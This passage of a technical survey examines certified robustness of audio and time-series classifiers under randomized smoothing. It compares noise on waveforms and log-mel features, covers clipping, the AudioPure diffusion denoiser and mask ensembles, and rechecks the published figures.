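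There is no simple way to convert a guarantee about log-mel features into one about sound, because the logarithm magnifies changes in quiet parts of the feature table. Suppose two entries have energies of 1 and 0.01, and an attacker adds 0.01 to both. With natural logarithms, the first entry moves by 0.01 and the second by 0.69. At a noise level of 0.02, the largest feature radius certifiable with 10,000 noisy copies is 0.064, so the change in the quiet entry alone is more than ten times that radius.

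A large change to the waveform can also leave the features unchanged. Flipping the sign of every sample moves the waveform by twice its own norm, thousands of times further than any radius in the study, but its log-mel features stay exactly the same. Converting a feature radius into a waveform radius would require a proven limit on how far the features can move for a given change in the waveform, and that limit is very loose near silence.

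The third option adds noise to the waveform and then clips or rescales the result. Clipping replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below −1 with −1. If clipping counts as part of the base classifier, the guarantee covers the same waveform changes as before, but it applies only to the network with clipping, not to the same network without it. Park and colleagues make this distinction in their derivation, but in their results section they describe clipping as changing "the perturbation set being certified". The derivation is right, because clipping changes only the classifier.

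The three radii therefore can't be ranked as measures of one network's robustness. A feature radius of 0.064 and a waveform radius of 0.064 are distances in different spaces. Waveform radii with and without clipping have the same units, so a buyer could fairly use them to choose between two complete systems, but neither radius can substitute for the other.

### Results with noise on the waveform

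Park and colleagues used a small convolutional network with four blocks and 64 frequency bands. They trained it for 30 epochs on keywords and 200 on ESC-50, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the waveforms. They certified it at four noise levels, using 10,000 noisy copies per clip and a failure probability of 0.001. The keyword results are averages over three training runs, each tested on 5,074 clips. The ESC-50 results are averages over three runs on each of five splits of the data, with 400 test clips per split.

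Their accuracy figure is clean accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors.

| Noise level σ | Median radius, both datasets | Keyword accuracy | Keyword certified SNR | ESC-50 accuracy | ESC-50 certified SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.007996 | 92.25% | 83.98 dB | 68.70% | 90.97 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.015993 | 92.55% | 77.96 dB | 68.53% | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.031986 | 92.65% | 71.94 dB | 68.17% | 78.93 dB |
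| 0.02 | 0.063972 | 92.10% | 65.92 dB | 65.53% | 72.91 dB |

Increasing the noise eightfold made no measurable difference to keyword accuracy. The four accuracies differ by at most 0.55 points, and each has a margin of about ±0.5 or ±0.6. Accuracy on ESC-50 fell 3.2 points between the lowest and highest noise levels, with margins of ±1.8 to ±3.0. The highest level is four times the training noise. Training a separate network for each noise level, as Cohen and colleagues did, might have prevented some of this drop.

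The study does not give an undefended accuracy, so the total loss of accuracy from smoothing is unknown. On keywords the loss is probably small, because accuracy would otherwise have fallen as the noise grew. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) starts from a better network for this dataset, an ordinary transformer that gets 98.37% on all 35 words. That is a different test from the twelve-answer one, but the result suggests that the study's small network causes more of the errors than the noise does.

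The radii are much less informative than the accuracies because the medians are at the sampling ceiling at σ = 0.0025 and at the three higher noise levels. Unanimous votes are unsurprising with such quiet noise, since the noisy copies are nearly identical to the original.

The decibel figures add no information except the length of the clips. The keyword and ESC-50 figures both fit clips scaled to a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1. At that level, a five-second clip has a norm of √80,000, or 282.8, which gives 90.97 dB. Each doubling of σ subtracts 6.02 dB. Once we know that most votes are unanimous, we can calculate every radius and decibel figure in the table without running the network.

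The 7 dB gap between the datasets comes from clip length, so it is not evidence that environmental sounds are harder to protect. After the volume adjustment, the waveforms differ in energy only because the environmental clips are five times as long as the keyword clips, and 10 log₁₀(5) ≈ 6.99 dB. Cutting the environmental sounds into one-second pieces at the same volume would remove the gap if the votes stayed unanimous.

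When the median certified radius equals the maximum, the certified accuracy at larger radii is also uncertain. For keywords at σ = 0.02, the share of clips that are both correct and certified at the maximum radius of 0.064 could be anywhere from a little over 40% to 92%. Reporting certified accuracy at a few fixed radii would have resolved this uncertainty.

For the log-mel comparison, the researchers used a noise level of 0.02 on both the waveform and the features. On ESC-50, feature noise gave 68.42% and waveform noise 65.53%. On keywords, feature noise gave 91.59% and waveform noise 92.10%. The two tests are not equivalent, because a standard deviation of 0.02 is a faint hiss on a waveform but a small random error in the logarithm of each energy on the features. The 2.9-point advantage on ESC-50 shows that the network performs slightly better under this feature noise, which is no reason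 to prefer it if the attacker alters the sound itself.

### The choice of volume

The same noise level can be faint or loud relative to a clip, depending on the gain. With clips at an RMS level of 1, the noise is 52 dB below the sound at σ = 0.0025 and 34 dB below it at σ = 0.02. Park and colleagues show that multiplying a clip by a factor c at a fixed radius adds 20·log₁₀(c) dB to its certified SNR.

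Speech in a digital file normally has an RMS level far below 1, which only a signal that stays at the limits of the scale could reach. The test recordings in *Effect of Language Proficiency on Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms* (2020) have a speech level 26 dB below that maximum, or an RMS level of about 0.05. Raising such a clip to an RMS level of 1 multiplies its amplitude by 20. If the keyword clips had been left at this typical level, noise of 0.0025 would have been only 26 dB below the speech, and a unanimous vote would have certified 58 dB instead of 84 dB.

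On the original scale, the study's noise levels range from about 0.000125 to 0.001. The streaming experiments in the previous section used at least 200 times as much noise on spoken digits. Park and colleagues stopped raising the noise before keyword accuracy began to fall, so they could have certified larger changes with more noise. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), covered in the next section, certifies speech commands under much louder noise.

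### Clipping and rescaling after the noise

At σ = 0.0025, clipping reduced keyword accuracy from 92.25% to 80.05% and ESC-50 accuracy from 68.70% to 53.70%. To explain this, Park and colleagues took the difference between the clean clip and the waveform that reaches the network, and divided its norm by the norm of the added noise. A ratio of 1 means that the step after the noise is added left the size of the disturbance unchanged.

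| Step after adding the noise | Ratio, keywords | Ratio, ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rescaling to the clean clip's RMS level | 0.999985 | 0.999996 |
| Clipping to between −1 and 1 | 271.65 | 230.64 |
| Rescaling to the clean clip's peak | 351.03 | 350.61 |

The volume setting explains the clipping figures. At an RMS level of 1 and σ = 0.0025, the norm of a clip is 400 times the norm of the noise, so a ratio of 271.65 means that the network's input differs from the clean clip by 68% of the clip's norm. For ESC-50, the difference is 58%. Noise this quiet cannot push so many values past the limits. Speech with an RMS level of 1 has peaks several times as high, which were already far outside the limits before noise was added, and clipping cut them off.

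Clipping would do the same damage without noise. The 12-point loss on keywords measures how badly the network copes with heavily distorted speech, and a network trained on clipped sound might lose less. At typical recording levels, the peaks would fit between −1 and 1, and clipping after such quiet noise would change almost nothing. Checking that the volume setting matches the clipping limits would catch this problem.

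The figure for peak rescaling does not match the printed formula, which multiplies the noisy clip by the clean clip's peak and divides it by the noisy clip's peak. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0025 hardly changes a peak of several units, so the multiplier should be very close to 1 and the ratio about 1.01. A ratio of 351.03 means the difference was 88% of the clip's norm. Dividing a clip by a peak of about 8.2 would produce this difference, because it would shrink the clip to 12% of its size. The code probably rescaled each clip to a peak of 1.

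Such rescaling turns the volume down by 18 dB without changing the shape of the sound. Its ratio is larger than clipping's, even though clipping destroys part of the sound. The ratio is a poor measure of harm because it does not distinguish a change of volume from distortion. The paper gives no accuracy for peak rescaling that would allow a direct comparison with clipping.

Park and colleagues also report the average relative difference between the two norms. For ratios this large, it should equal the average ratio minus 1. They report 264.27 for clipped keywords and 238.81 for clipped environmental sounds, but calculating it from the table gives 270.65 and 229.64. The figures would be consistent if the relative differences were means and the ratios were medians. The discrepancy is at most 4% and does not affect the explanation above.

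### When a later step breaks the guarantee

Clipping the noisy audio keeps the certificate valid because it applies the same rule to the noisy copies of the original recording and to those of the altered one. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that a fixed step after the noise preserves the proof's comparison of the two sets of copies, while a rule that changes with the input needs its own analysis.

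Park and colleagues' printed rescaling formulas don't meet this condition because they rescale each noisy copy to the level or peak of the clean clip. A device that receives an altered clip doesn't have the clean one, so it would use the altered clip's level or peak instead, and the noisy copies of the two clips would be rescaled by different rules. Rescaling to a constant avoids the problem. For the RMS version, a constant of 1 gives the same result on clean clips, since they all start at that level. For the peak version, the code seems to have used a constant already, judging by the numbers.

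Discarding some of the noisy copies is riskier. A keyword spotter often has a first stage that filters out sound without speech, and someone might count votes only from the copies that pass it. Khilji and colleagues give an example in which the filter rejects nine copies out of ten and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes. Putting 0.9 into the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ, but only 9% of all copies passed and voted for that class. If a single rival received the other 1%, the valid radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)), or 0.49σ.

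The error arises because an attacker who alters the input can change the share of copies that pass. The general remedy is to keep the rejected copies in the total. Khilji and colleagues tested both calculations on CIFAR-10 photographs with a filter that kept only confident answers. At a radius of 0.5, 60.07% of the photographs counted as certified under the faulty calculation and 32.02% under the valid one. They also searched 128 of the photographs for failures and confirmed 12 cases where the answer changed inside the reported radius. The experiment used images, but the argument applies to any input, including sound.

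### Changes smaller than a rounding error

Warden released Speech Commands as 16-bit files, which store each value in steps of about 0.00003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Rounding to the nearest step adds an error with an RMS size of about 0.0000088, the step divided by √12. This error is 75 dB below speech at the typical level of 0.05.

The certified changes for keywords are 66 to 84 dB below it. At the two lower noise levels, the median radius is therefore smaller than the rounding error from storing the sound in a file. At σ = 0.01 the radius is 1.4 times the norm of that error, and at σ = 0.02 it is 2.9 times. The next table gives the radii as the number of values an attacker could change by one step each.

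| Noise level σ | Certified change, below the speech | Values that can move by one step, out of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 84 dB | 170 |
| 0.005 | 78 dB | 690 |
| 0.01 | 72 dB | 2,760 |
| 0.02 | 66 dB | 11,000 |

Even the strongest of these certificates does not cover moving every value in the file by the smallest possible amount.

How the rounding error compares with the radius depends on how loud the clip is. If the word fills half the clip and the rest is nearly silent, the RMS level of the whole clip drops by 3 dB. The rounding error is then only 72 dB below that level, almost exactly the radius for σ = 0.01. Warden kept clips whose average absolute value was as low as 0.004. If such a clip has an RMS level of 0.008, its rounding error is 59 dB below the sound and larger than every median radius for keywords. Warden's volunteers also sent their recordings in a lossy compressed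 format, and such compression usually changes a waveform far more than rounding does.

The network handled much larger random noise without difficulty, so none of this means that rounding would fool it. But the guarantee covers only changes so small that an attacker would have little reason to stay within them. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests its defense for speech transcription against changes 27 dB below the speech, which are about 88 times as large as those certified at σ = 0.02. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), a single fixed sound succeeded against 89% of the unseen recordings it was added to, at around 32 dB below the speech in a measure based on peak levels.

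Attacks on Speech Commands have used even larger changes. Bhattacharya and colleagues let two standard attacks change each value by up to 0.01. If their waveforms run from −1 to 1 at typical speech levels, the changes can be as little as 14 dB below the speech. The single-step attack reduced the transformer's accuracy from 98.37% to 91.12%, and the ten-step attack reduced it to 54.35%.

These are limits that researchers chose for their attacks, and smaller changes may also succeed. Evidence is missing on how an undefended keyword network behaves at 66 to 84 dB. Cohen and colleagues compared their certified accuracies with the accuracy of an undefended network under attack, which showed how much smoothing helped. Park and colleagues attacked neither the smoothed classifier nor an ordinary one. Their undefended network may already withstand nearly all changes this small, in which case smoothing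 adds a proof but little extra resistance.

### What an audio certificate should state

Park and colleagues recommend identifying the threat before choosing where to add noise. For interference at the microphone or corruption during transmission, the noise should be added to the waveform, with no clipping or rescaling afterward. If the concern is the stability of the features, noise can be added to them instead, provided the result is not presented as robustness to changes in sound. If the deployed system clips or rescales its input, that step should be listed in the certificate as part of the classifier.

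Each published result should state what is certified, where the noise enters, how the software sets the volume, and what processing follows the noise. It should give the radius both as a raw number and in decibels relative to the signal. This would prevent the most obvious confusion, such as ranking a feature certificate above a waveform certificate because its accuracy is higher.

The researchers include changes in microphone gain among the threats that waveform noise can address, but at σ = 0.02 the median radius covers a volume change of only 0.05%. Their software removes ordinary volume differences before adding the noise, so that step provides the protection, not the certificate. A later section covers guarantees designed for volume changes.

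The rules also leave out the number of noisy copies and the share of clips that reach the sampling ceiling. Researchers could follow every rule and still publish a median radius that would be the same for any dataset the network classifies easily. Stating the RMS level after normalization would also help, because without it a reader cannot tell whether a noise level of 0.02 is 34 dB or only 8 dB below the speech.

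## Spoken digits smoothed with loud noise, with and without a denoiser

Park and colleagues kept keyword accuracy high with very quiet noise, but certified only tiny changes. An earlier study, *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, used noise with at least 500 times the amplitude on the same scale. Its system, AudioPure, removes most of the noise before passing the clip to an ordinary classifier. On the ten spoken digits of Speech Commands, the guarantees cover changes as large as those in real attacks, but every smoothed classifier in the study classified fewer than half of the digits correctly.

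### Removing the noise before classifying

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy inputs. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a method that leaves an existing classifier unchanged and trains a second network to remove noise from the classifier's input. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed that an existing diffusion model can serve as the second network, because diffusion models are already trained to remove Gaussian noise.

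A diffusion model generates pictures or sounds by turning random noise into a clean signal. Its training examples are clean signals x mixed with noise:

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z, where z ~ N(0, I).

As the step n grows, ᾱₙ shrinks and the mixture gets noisier. The network takes xₙ and n as input and learns to estimate z. AudioPure uses the waveform model from *DiffWave* (Kong, Ping and colleagues, 2020), which processes all 16,000 values of a one-second clip at once.

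To certify a clip, Wu and colleagues combine this model with the usual vote:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the waveform.
2. Find the step n at which (1 − ᾱₙ)/ᾱₙ = σ², where the model's training examples had the same ratio of noise to signal, and multiply the noisy clip by √ᾱₙ to match them.
3. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise, subtract the estimate and undo the scaling.
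4. Compute a mel spectrogram of the result and classify it.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, 100,000 times in all, and turn the votes into a radius as before.

With the 200-step schedule that Kong and colleagues describe, a noise level of 0.5 corresponds to about step 66 and a level of 1.0 to about step 117. A diffusion model that generates speech from scratch works back through all the steps, removing a little noise at each one. AudioPure removes the noise in a single step. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognized photographs better after one step than after many. They suspect that the first estimate already uses all the information in the noisy input, so the fresh noise added at each later step can only destroy information. A single step also takes far less computation, which matters because every certificate requires thousands of votes.

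The theorem still holds with a denoiser for the same reason it holds with the clipping step in the previous section. The denoiser counts as part of the base classifier and processes noisy copies of the original and altered clips in the same way, so the certificate still covers changes to the waveform for the denoiser and classifier together. A bad denoiser lowers the winning class's share of the vote, and therefore the certified radius, but can't make a certificate false. The proof also allows a denoiser that draws its own random numbers, but not one that receives the clean clip as well as the noisy copy.

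### The certified results

Wu and colleagues compared three base classifiers: an ordinary one, one trained on noise of the same level, and an ordinary one with the denoiser applied to its input. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at each radius, with clean accuracy at radius 0.

| Base classifier | σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
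| Trained on noise | 0.5 | 49 | 39 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Denoiser first | 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 13 |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on noise | 1.0 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Denoiser first | 1.0 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

The study's main classifier is 100% accurate on the digits when undefended, so smoothing at σ = 0.5 lowers accuracy by at least 51 percentage points even without an attack.

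At small radii, the denoiser does no better than training on noise. The study reports whole percentages without margins of error. If they come from about 100 clips, the number used in its timing test, each is uncertain by up to 10 points, and the difference between 40% and 39% at a radius of 0.25 is well within that uncertainty. At σ = 0.5, the introduction's claim of certified accuracy "over 5% higher" than the baselines is true only for radii of 1.0 and above.

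The denoiser's advantage at large radii comes from clips with almost unanimous votes. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires about 69% of the votes, while a radius of 1.5 requires 99.87%. The denoised classifier reaches the higher threshold on 13% of clips, compared with 3% for the noise-trained one. This is probably because the denoiser, when it works, produces something close to a clean digit, which the ordinary classifier recognizes as reliably as usual.

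But 13% is low for a choice among ten digits. A program that always answered "six" would be right on about 10% of the clips, and because its vote would be unanimous, at σ = 0.5 it would keep that 10% up to the sampling ceiling of 1.91. The ordinary network at σ = 1.0 seems to behave much like this program, staying at 7% or 8% up to a radius of 0.75. The denoised classifier is clearly better than a constant answer at radii up to about 1.0, where it certifies 21%, but at 1.5 there is little evidence that it recognizes anything.

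Doubling the noise from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1.0 didn't help at any radius in the table, and the denoised classifier did worse at every one. The louder noise could do better only at larger radii than the table covers, and its certified accuracy is already down to 8% at the last radius listed. On the photographs that Cohen and colleagues tested, by contrast, the loudest noise gave the best result at a radius of 1.5. Wu and colleagues point out that the denoiser's lead over noise training at small radii is larger at σ = 1.0, and suggest that a network may not learn at all from examples this noisy.

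### Why the loss is so large

On a scale from −1 to 1, speech at a typical recording level has an RMS level of about 0.05. Noise with an RMS level of 0.5 is ten times that, or 20 dB louder than the speech, and noise of 1.0 is 26 dB louder. Digits remain partly recognizable because the noise spreads evenly over all frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, while a vowel concentrates its energy in a few narrow bands. If most of that energy lies in bands totaling 400 Hz, the noise in those bands is 13 dB weaker than the noise as a whole, which still leaves noise of 0.5 7 dB louder than the speech.

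The study does not state the range of its waveforms, but its appendix supports this scale by describing changes of 0.03 per value as bringing "significant distortions to audio". Such a change is only 4 dB below speech with an RMS level of 0.05, which fits the description. It would be 30 dB below clips raised to an RMS level of 1, as in Park and colleagues' experiments.

The paper's notation leaves some doubt about the exact noise level. The appendix writes the added noise as √σ · z, which would make σ a variance, the standard deviation at the lower level 0.71, and the noise another 3 dB louder. The main text follows Carlini and colleagues, who use σ for the standard deviation. Carlini and colleagues also halved their radii to convert from a scale of −1 to 1 to the 0-to-1 scale usual for images. If σ is a standard deviation, the radii here can't have been halved, because the largest possible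 radius at σ = 0.5 would then be 0.95, and the table has 21% of clips certified at 1.0.

The same amplitude of noise does much less harm to a photograph. The lowest noise level in the image experiments was 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. At that level, the denoised classifier got 88.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs right, compared with 97.9% for the undefended classifier. Pixel values spread over much of the available range, while speech waveform values mostly stay close to zero.

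Accuracy falls, but the certified changes are large. A radius of 0.25 is 28 dB below typical speech and a radius of 1.0 is 16 dB below, whereas Park and colleagues' largest median radius was 66 dB below.

Such loud noise was probably unnecessary for the smaller radii. At σ = 0.1, the noise is only 6 dB louder than the speech. A clip would need 99.4% of the votes for a radius of 0.25, which is demanding, but the speech would be far easier to denoise. Wu and colleagues certified only at σ = 0.5 and above, so their 40% at radius 0.25 is a result for one loud setting and not the best that denoising can do.

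### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The same study reports a much more encouraging figure for changes of almost the same size. It tested AudioPure against projected gradient descent by an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the denoiser. The changes had an ℓ2 limit of 0.253, equivalent to changing every value by 0.002. After 100 steps, AudioPure still labeled 84% of the clips correctly, compared with 65% for a classifier trained on adversarial examples and none for the undefended classifier. AudioPure's accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% from 20 steps onward, so more steps had stopped helping the attacker.

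The 84% measured robustness and the 40% proven robustness come from two different systems.

| | Attack test | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | about 0.024 | 0.5 |
| Denoising | three small steps | one large step |
| Answer | a single random run | vote over 100,000 copies |
| Clean accuracy | 97% | 45% |
| Accuracy against changes of about 0.25 | 84% under the attack | at least 40% under any attack |

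The noise in the attack test has a standard deviation of √0.0006, calculated from three steps of DiffWave's 200-step schedule. It is 26 dB quieter than the certification noise, which puts it about 6 dB below typical speech, while the certification noise is about 20 dB above speech.

The loud-noise system's accuracy under the worst attack is between 40% and 45%. The certificate guarantees the lower bound, and the upper bound is the clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the recording unchanged. A better attack or a better theorem could therefore move the estimate by at most 5 points. Nearly all of the difference between 84% and 40% comes from the loud noise lowering accuracy on speech that no attacker has changed.

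By contrast, if the lightly purified system were turned into a majority vote and certified with 100,000 copies, its sampling ceiling would be about 0.09, so its certified accuracy at 0.25 would be zero however well it performed. The 84% is an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst change of that size. Theory provides no lower limit, so the true accuracy could be close to 84% or far below it.

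*Diffusion-based Defences for Adversarial Audio*, an unsigned and undated student project page, reports a rerun in which AudioPure kept only 29% accuracy under a 100-step ℓ2 attack, which suggests caution. Its 95% clean accuracy for AudioPure is close to the original figure, but the page does not give the size of the changes it allowed, so the attack may have been larger than the original one. Even if the rerun is sound, it does not affect the 40% certified accuracy, which holds for any attack within the certified radius.

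Quieter noise would give the lightly purified system a smaller guarantee but reduce its accuracy much less. A radius of 0.09 is about 37 dB below typical speech, far stronger than the quiet-noise certificates of the previous section. The purifier's clean accuracy of 97% suggests that the system could certify many digits at close to that radius, though it would use one denoising step instead of the three used in the attack test. Wu and colleagues did not run this experiment.

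Their attack tests do indicate how quickly accuracy falls as noise grows. Against a weaker, 10-step attack that could change each value by up to 0.002, accuracy fell from 89% with three diffusion steps to 67% with ten, which add noise of only about 0.07. When the attack could change each value by up to 0.016, accuracy was higher with five diffusion steps (69%) than with three (53%), because the louder noise masked more of the attacker's change.

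Replacing the waveform denoiser with an image diffusion model that cleans spectrograms reduced accuracy under the 100-step ℓ2 attack from 84% to 49%. The waveform denoiser is also better suited to certification, because the smoothing noise is Gaussian on the waveform but not after conversion to a mel spectrogram.

The denoiser's contribution to the tested robustness is less clear. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, ran an AudioPure-style purifier with and without its denoising stage on a system that checks a speaker's identity. The error rates under attack were very close, so most of the protection came from the added noise. They tested a different task and certified nothing, but the finding fits the digit results at small radii, where a network trained on noise kept up without a denoiser.

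### The mismatch between denoised and clean inputs

Since AudioPure, research on denoised smoothing has concentrated on what the denoiser leaves behind. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from the formula for the denoised input. If the noise was σz and the model's estimate is σẑ, the classifier receives

x̂ = x + σ(z − ẑ).

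Any error in the estimate is multiplied by the noise level σ before it reaches the classifier. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ. A classifier trained only on clean pictures is less accurate on denoised ones because its training did not include this leftover error.

The formula shows why the digits are a hard case. At σ = 0.5, a 10% error in the noise estimate leaves a residue with an RMS level of 0.05, as loud as the speech. A denoiser that returned only silence would have the same error, so the error must be considerably below 10% before the classifier gets anything useful.

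Hedayatnia and colleagues keep the denoiser fixed and retrain the classifier. They draw random noise, shift it in the direction that most harms the classifier's performance after denoising, and train the classifier on the result. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the theorem applies unchanged. They compared this method with a classifier trained on clean images and with one fine-tuned on denoised images, which Carlini and colleagues had already tried. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using the best noise level for each entry.

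| Radius (pixels from 0 to 1) | Trained on clean pictures | Fine-tuned on denoised pictures | Fine-tuned on the hardest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.4% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.0% | 42.8% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from training the classifier on denoised inputs. The harder training adds to the gain at larger radii but not at 0.25. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 68% to 74%, though this was measured on only 100 images.

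AudioPure's classifier had no such preparation because the system was designed to work with any pretrained classifier without retraining. Fine-tuning it on denoised digits is an obvious next experiment. The image results make an improvement likely, but we can't use them to predict its size, because fine-tuning can't recover a word that the denoiser has erased.

Other researchers modified the denoising approach. *DiffSmooth* (2023) denoises each noisy copy once, then classifies several slightly perturbed versions of the result, which takes much less compute than denoising again. *Consistency Purification* addresses the problem that one-step denoising can produce unrealistic images. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) drops the separate classifier and labels noisy inputs with the diffusion model. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) keeps the denoiser but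 chooses the noise level for each input.

All of these improvements were developed for images, and none seems to have been applied to a certified audio classifier. Researchers have continued to work on purifying audio, but they test their methods against attacks rather than certifying them. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) adjusts the strength of purification to each recording and measures how often altered fake speech gets past a detector. The 2023 figures still appear to be the only ones for certified keyword recognition with a denoiser.

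## Gestures and other sensor recordings smoothed with ensembles

Classifiers of movement recordings can tolerate much more noise, relative to the signal, than classifiers of speech. In *Boosting Certificate Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) smoothed classifiers for short series of readings, including wrist gestures. Noise almost as strong as the gesture signal barely reduced accuracy. They also tried to enlarge the certified radii by averaging several network outputs for each noisy copy. One of their two main measures, the average certified radius (ACR), can be very misleading. On one dataset, it rose 22-fold while the classifiers came close to giving every input the same answer.

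### The recordings

The study uses six datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. Three of them, CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ, contain cricket umpires' signals. According to UCR Archive's *CricketZ* (2018), actors performed twelve signals, such as "no ball" and "six", while wearing a wristband with accelerometers. Each dataset covers one axis of movement and has 390 training and 390 test series of 300 readings each. Because all three datasets record the same kind of gesture, their results are weaker evidence than results from three unrelated datasets.

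The other three datasets are artificial. Dong and colleagues list SyntheticControl and CBF as simulated. They list ChlorineConcentration as sensor data, but according to *Chlorine concentration data set*, its readings come from software that simulates water pipes. ChlorineConcentration has three classes and 3,840 test series of 166 readings each.

Dong and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network and an attention network on each dataset, at noise levels from 0.1 to 1.6. They used 1,000 noisy copies to certify each series, which limits the radius to about 2.46σ. On the easy CBF dataset, the average radius at σ = 0.1 is 0.248. This exceeds the limit of 0.246 by less than 1%, so their confidence interval must be slightly too narrow.

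### One network with five masks

Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks can make a base classifier more consistent under noise, but five networks take five times as long to train. Dong and colleagues instead train one network and vary its input. During training, they add noise to each series and then set some readings to zero. The pattern of zeros, called a mask, changes every time. One type of mask covers scattered readings, about a tenth of the total, and the other covers unbroken stretches.

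Certification has four steps:

1. Draw five random masks and keep them for all inputs.
2. Add fresh noise to the series and run the network on five masked versions of the noisy copy.
3. Average the five outputs and count the top class as one vote.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 noisy copies and compute the radius from the votes.

Each decision takes 5,000 runs of the network. Like the denoiser in the previous section, the masks and the averaging count as part of the base classifier.

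Drawing fresh random masks for each noisy copy would be as valid as keeping them fixed, for the same reason that a denoiser may draw its own random numbers. Dong and colleagues say instead that the masks have to stay fixed, because the theorem requires the same output for the same input. Fresh masks might prevent the unstable results that a fixed random set can give, a problem the researchers leave for future work.

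### Why averaging should enlarge the radius

The margin z is the network's score for the winning class minus its score for a rival. With two classes, a noisy copy votes for the winner when z is above zero. If the noise gives z a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then p_A = Φ(μ/s), and the usual radius formula simplifies to

R = σμ/s.

The radius therefore grows when s shrinks and μ stays the same. Averaging m outputs with pairwise correlation ζ multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m. With five masks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 60% of its original value and the radius grows by 29%, but with a correlation of 0.9 the radius grows by only 4%. Adding masks cannot reduce the variance below ζ times its original value, which is consistent with the finding that the benefit leveled off at about five scattered masks or ten masks with stretches.

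The argument approximates the network as linear in the noise, which is doubtful when the noise is stronger than the signal. It also assumes that masking leaves the average output unchanged, which is reasonable only if the masks remove very little. A truly linear network would gain nothing from masking. Scattered masks that remove a tenth of the readings would reduce its average margin to 90% and the standard deviation of the five-mask average to 91%, so the radius would shrink by about 1%. Any real gain has to come from the network's nonlinearity or from the effect of masks on training.

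The variance in the derivation also includes differences between networks from separate training runs. Once training is over and the masks are fixed, only the noise can make the votes differ. Averaging may reduce the risk of getting a poor network by chance, but that is a separate benefit from making one network's votes more unanimous. These problems affect only the explanation, because the certificates depend on the votes.

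### The cost of noise on two datasets

The table shows results for the plain convolutional network without masks. The radius columns give the study's own average radius, and the last column of each group divides that average by the noise level.

| Noise level σ | CricketX accuracy | Average radius | Radius/σ | Chlorine accuracy | Average radius | Radius/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 0.230 | 2.30 | 82.1% | 0.144 | 1.44 |
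| 0.2 | 83.3% | 0.436 | 2.18 | 74.6% | 0.188 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 83.1% | 0.814 | 2.04 | 59.5% | 0.243 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 82.3% | 1.463 | 1.83 | 56.1% | 0.816 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 78.5% | 2.078 | 1.30 | 54.8% | 3.228 | 2.02 |

On the gestures, raising the noise level σ from 0.1 to 0.8 did not reduce accuracy. The archive usually scales each series to a variance of 1. If it did so here, noise of 0.8 would be 2 dB quieter than the gesture and noise of 1.6 would be 4 dB louder, and the average radius of 2.078 would be about 12% of the signal's norm, or 18 dB below it. The ratio of radius to σ falls steadily because louder noise makes the votes less unanimous.

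The chlorine classes depend on much finer details. On an undefended network, attacks that changed the input by 0.25 succeeded on 98% of chlorine series and 22% of CricketX gestures. Smoothing noise hides these details, and accuracy falls by 22.6 points between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4. But radius/σ then starts to rise, so the votes become more unanimous as the series become harder to recognize. A network whose output depends less and less on its input would produce this pattern.

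The average radii in the table can't be the standard ACR, which counts errors as zero. On CricketX at σ = 0.1, accuracy is 82.3% and the radius for each series is at most 0.246, so the ACR can't exceed 0.20, but the study reports 0.230. On the chlorine data at σ = 1.6, the maximum is about 2.2, but the study reports 3.228. The averages probably cover either correct predictions only or all predictions, including the radii of wrong ones. If they cover correct predictions only, the standard ACR at σ = 1.6 is 1.63 for CricketX and 1.77 for chlorine.

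### How a constant answer earns a large radius

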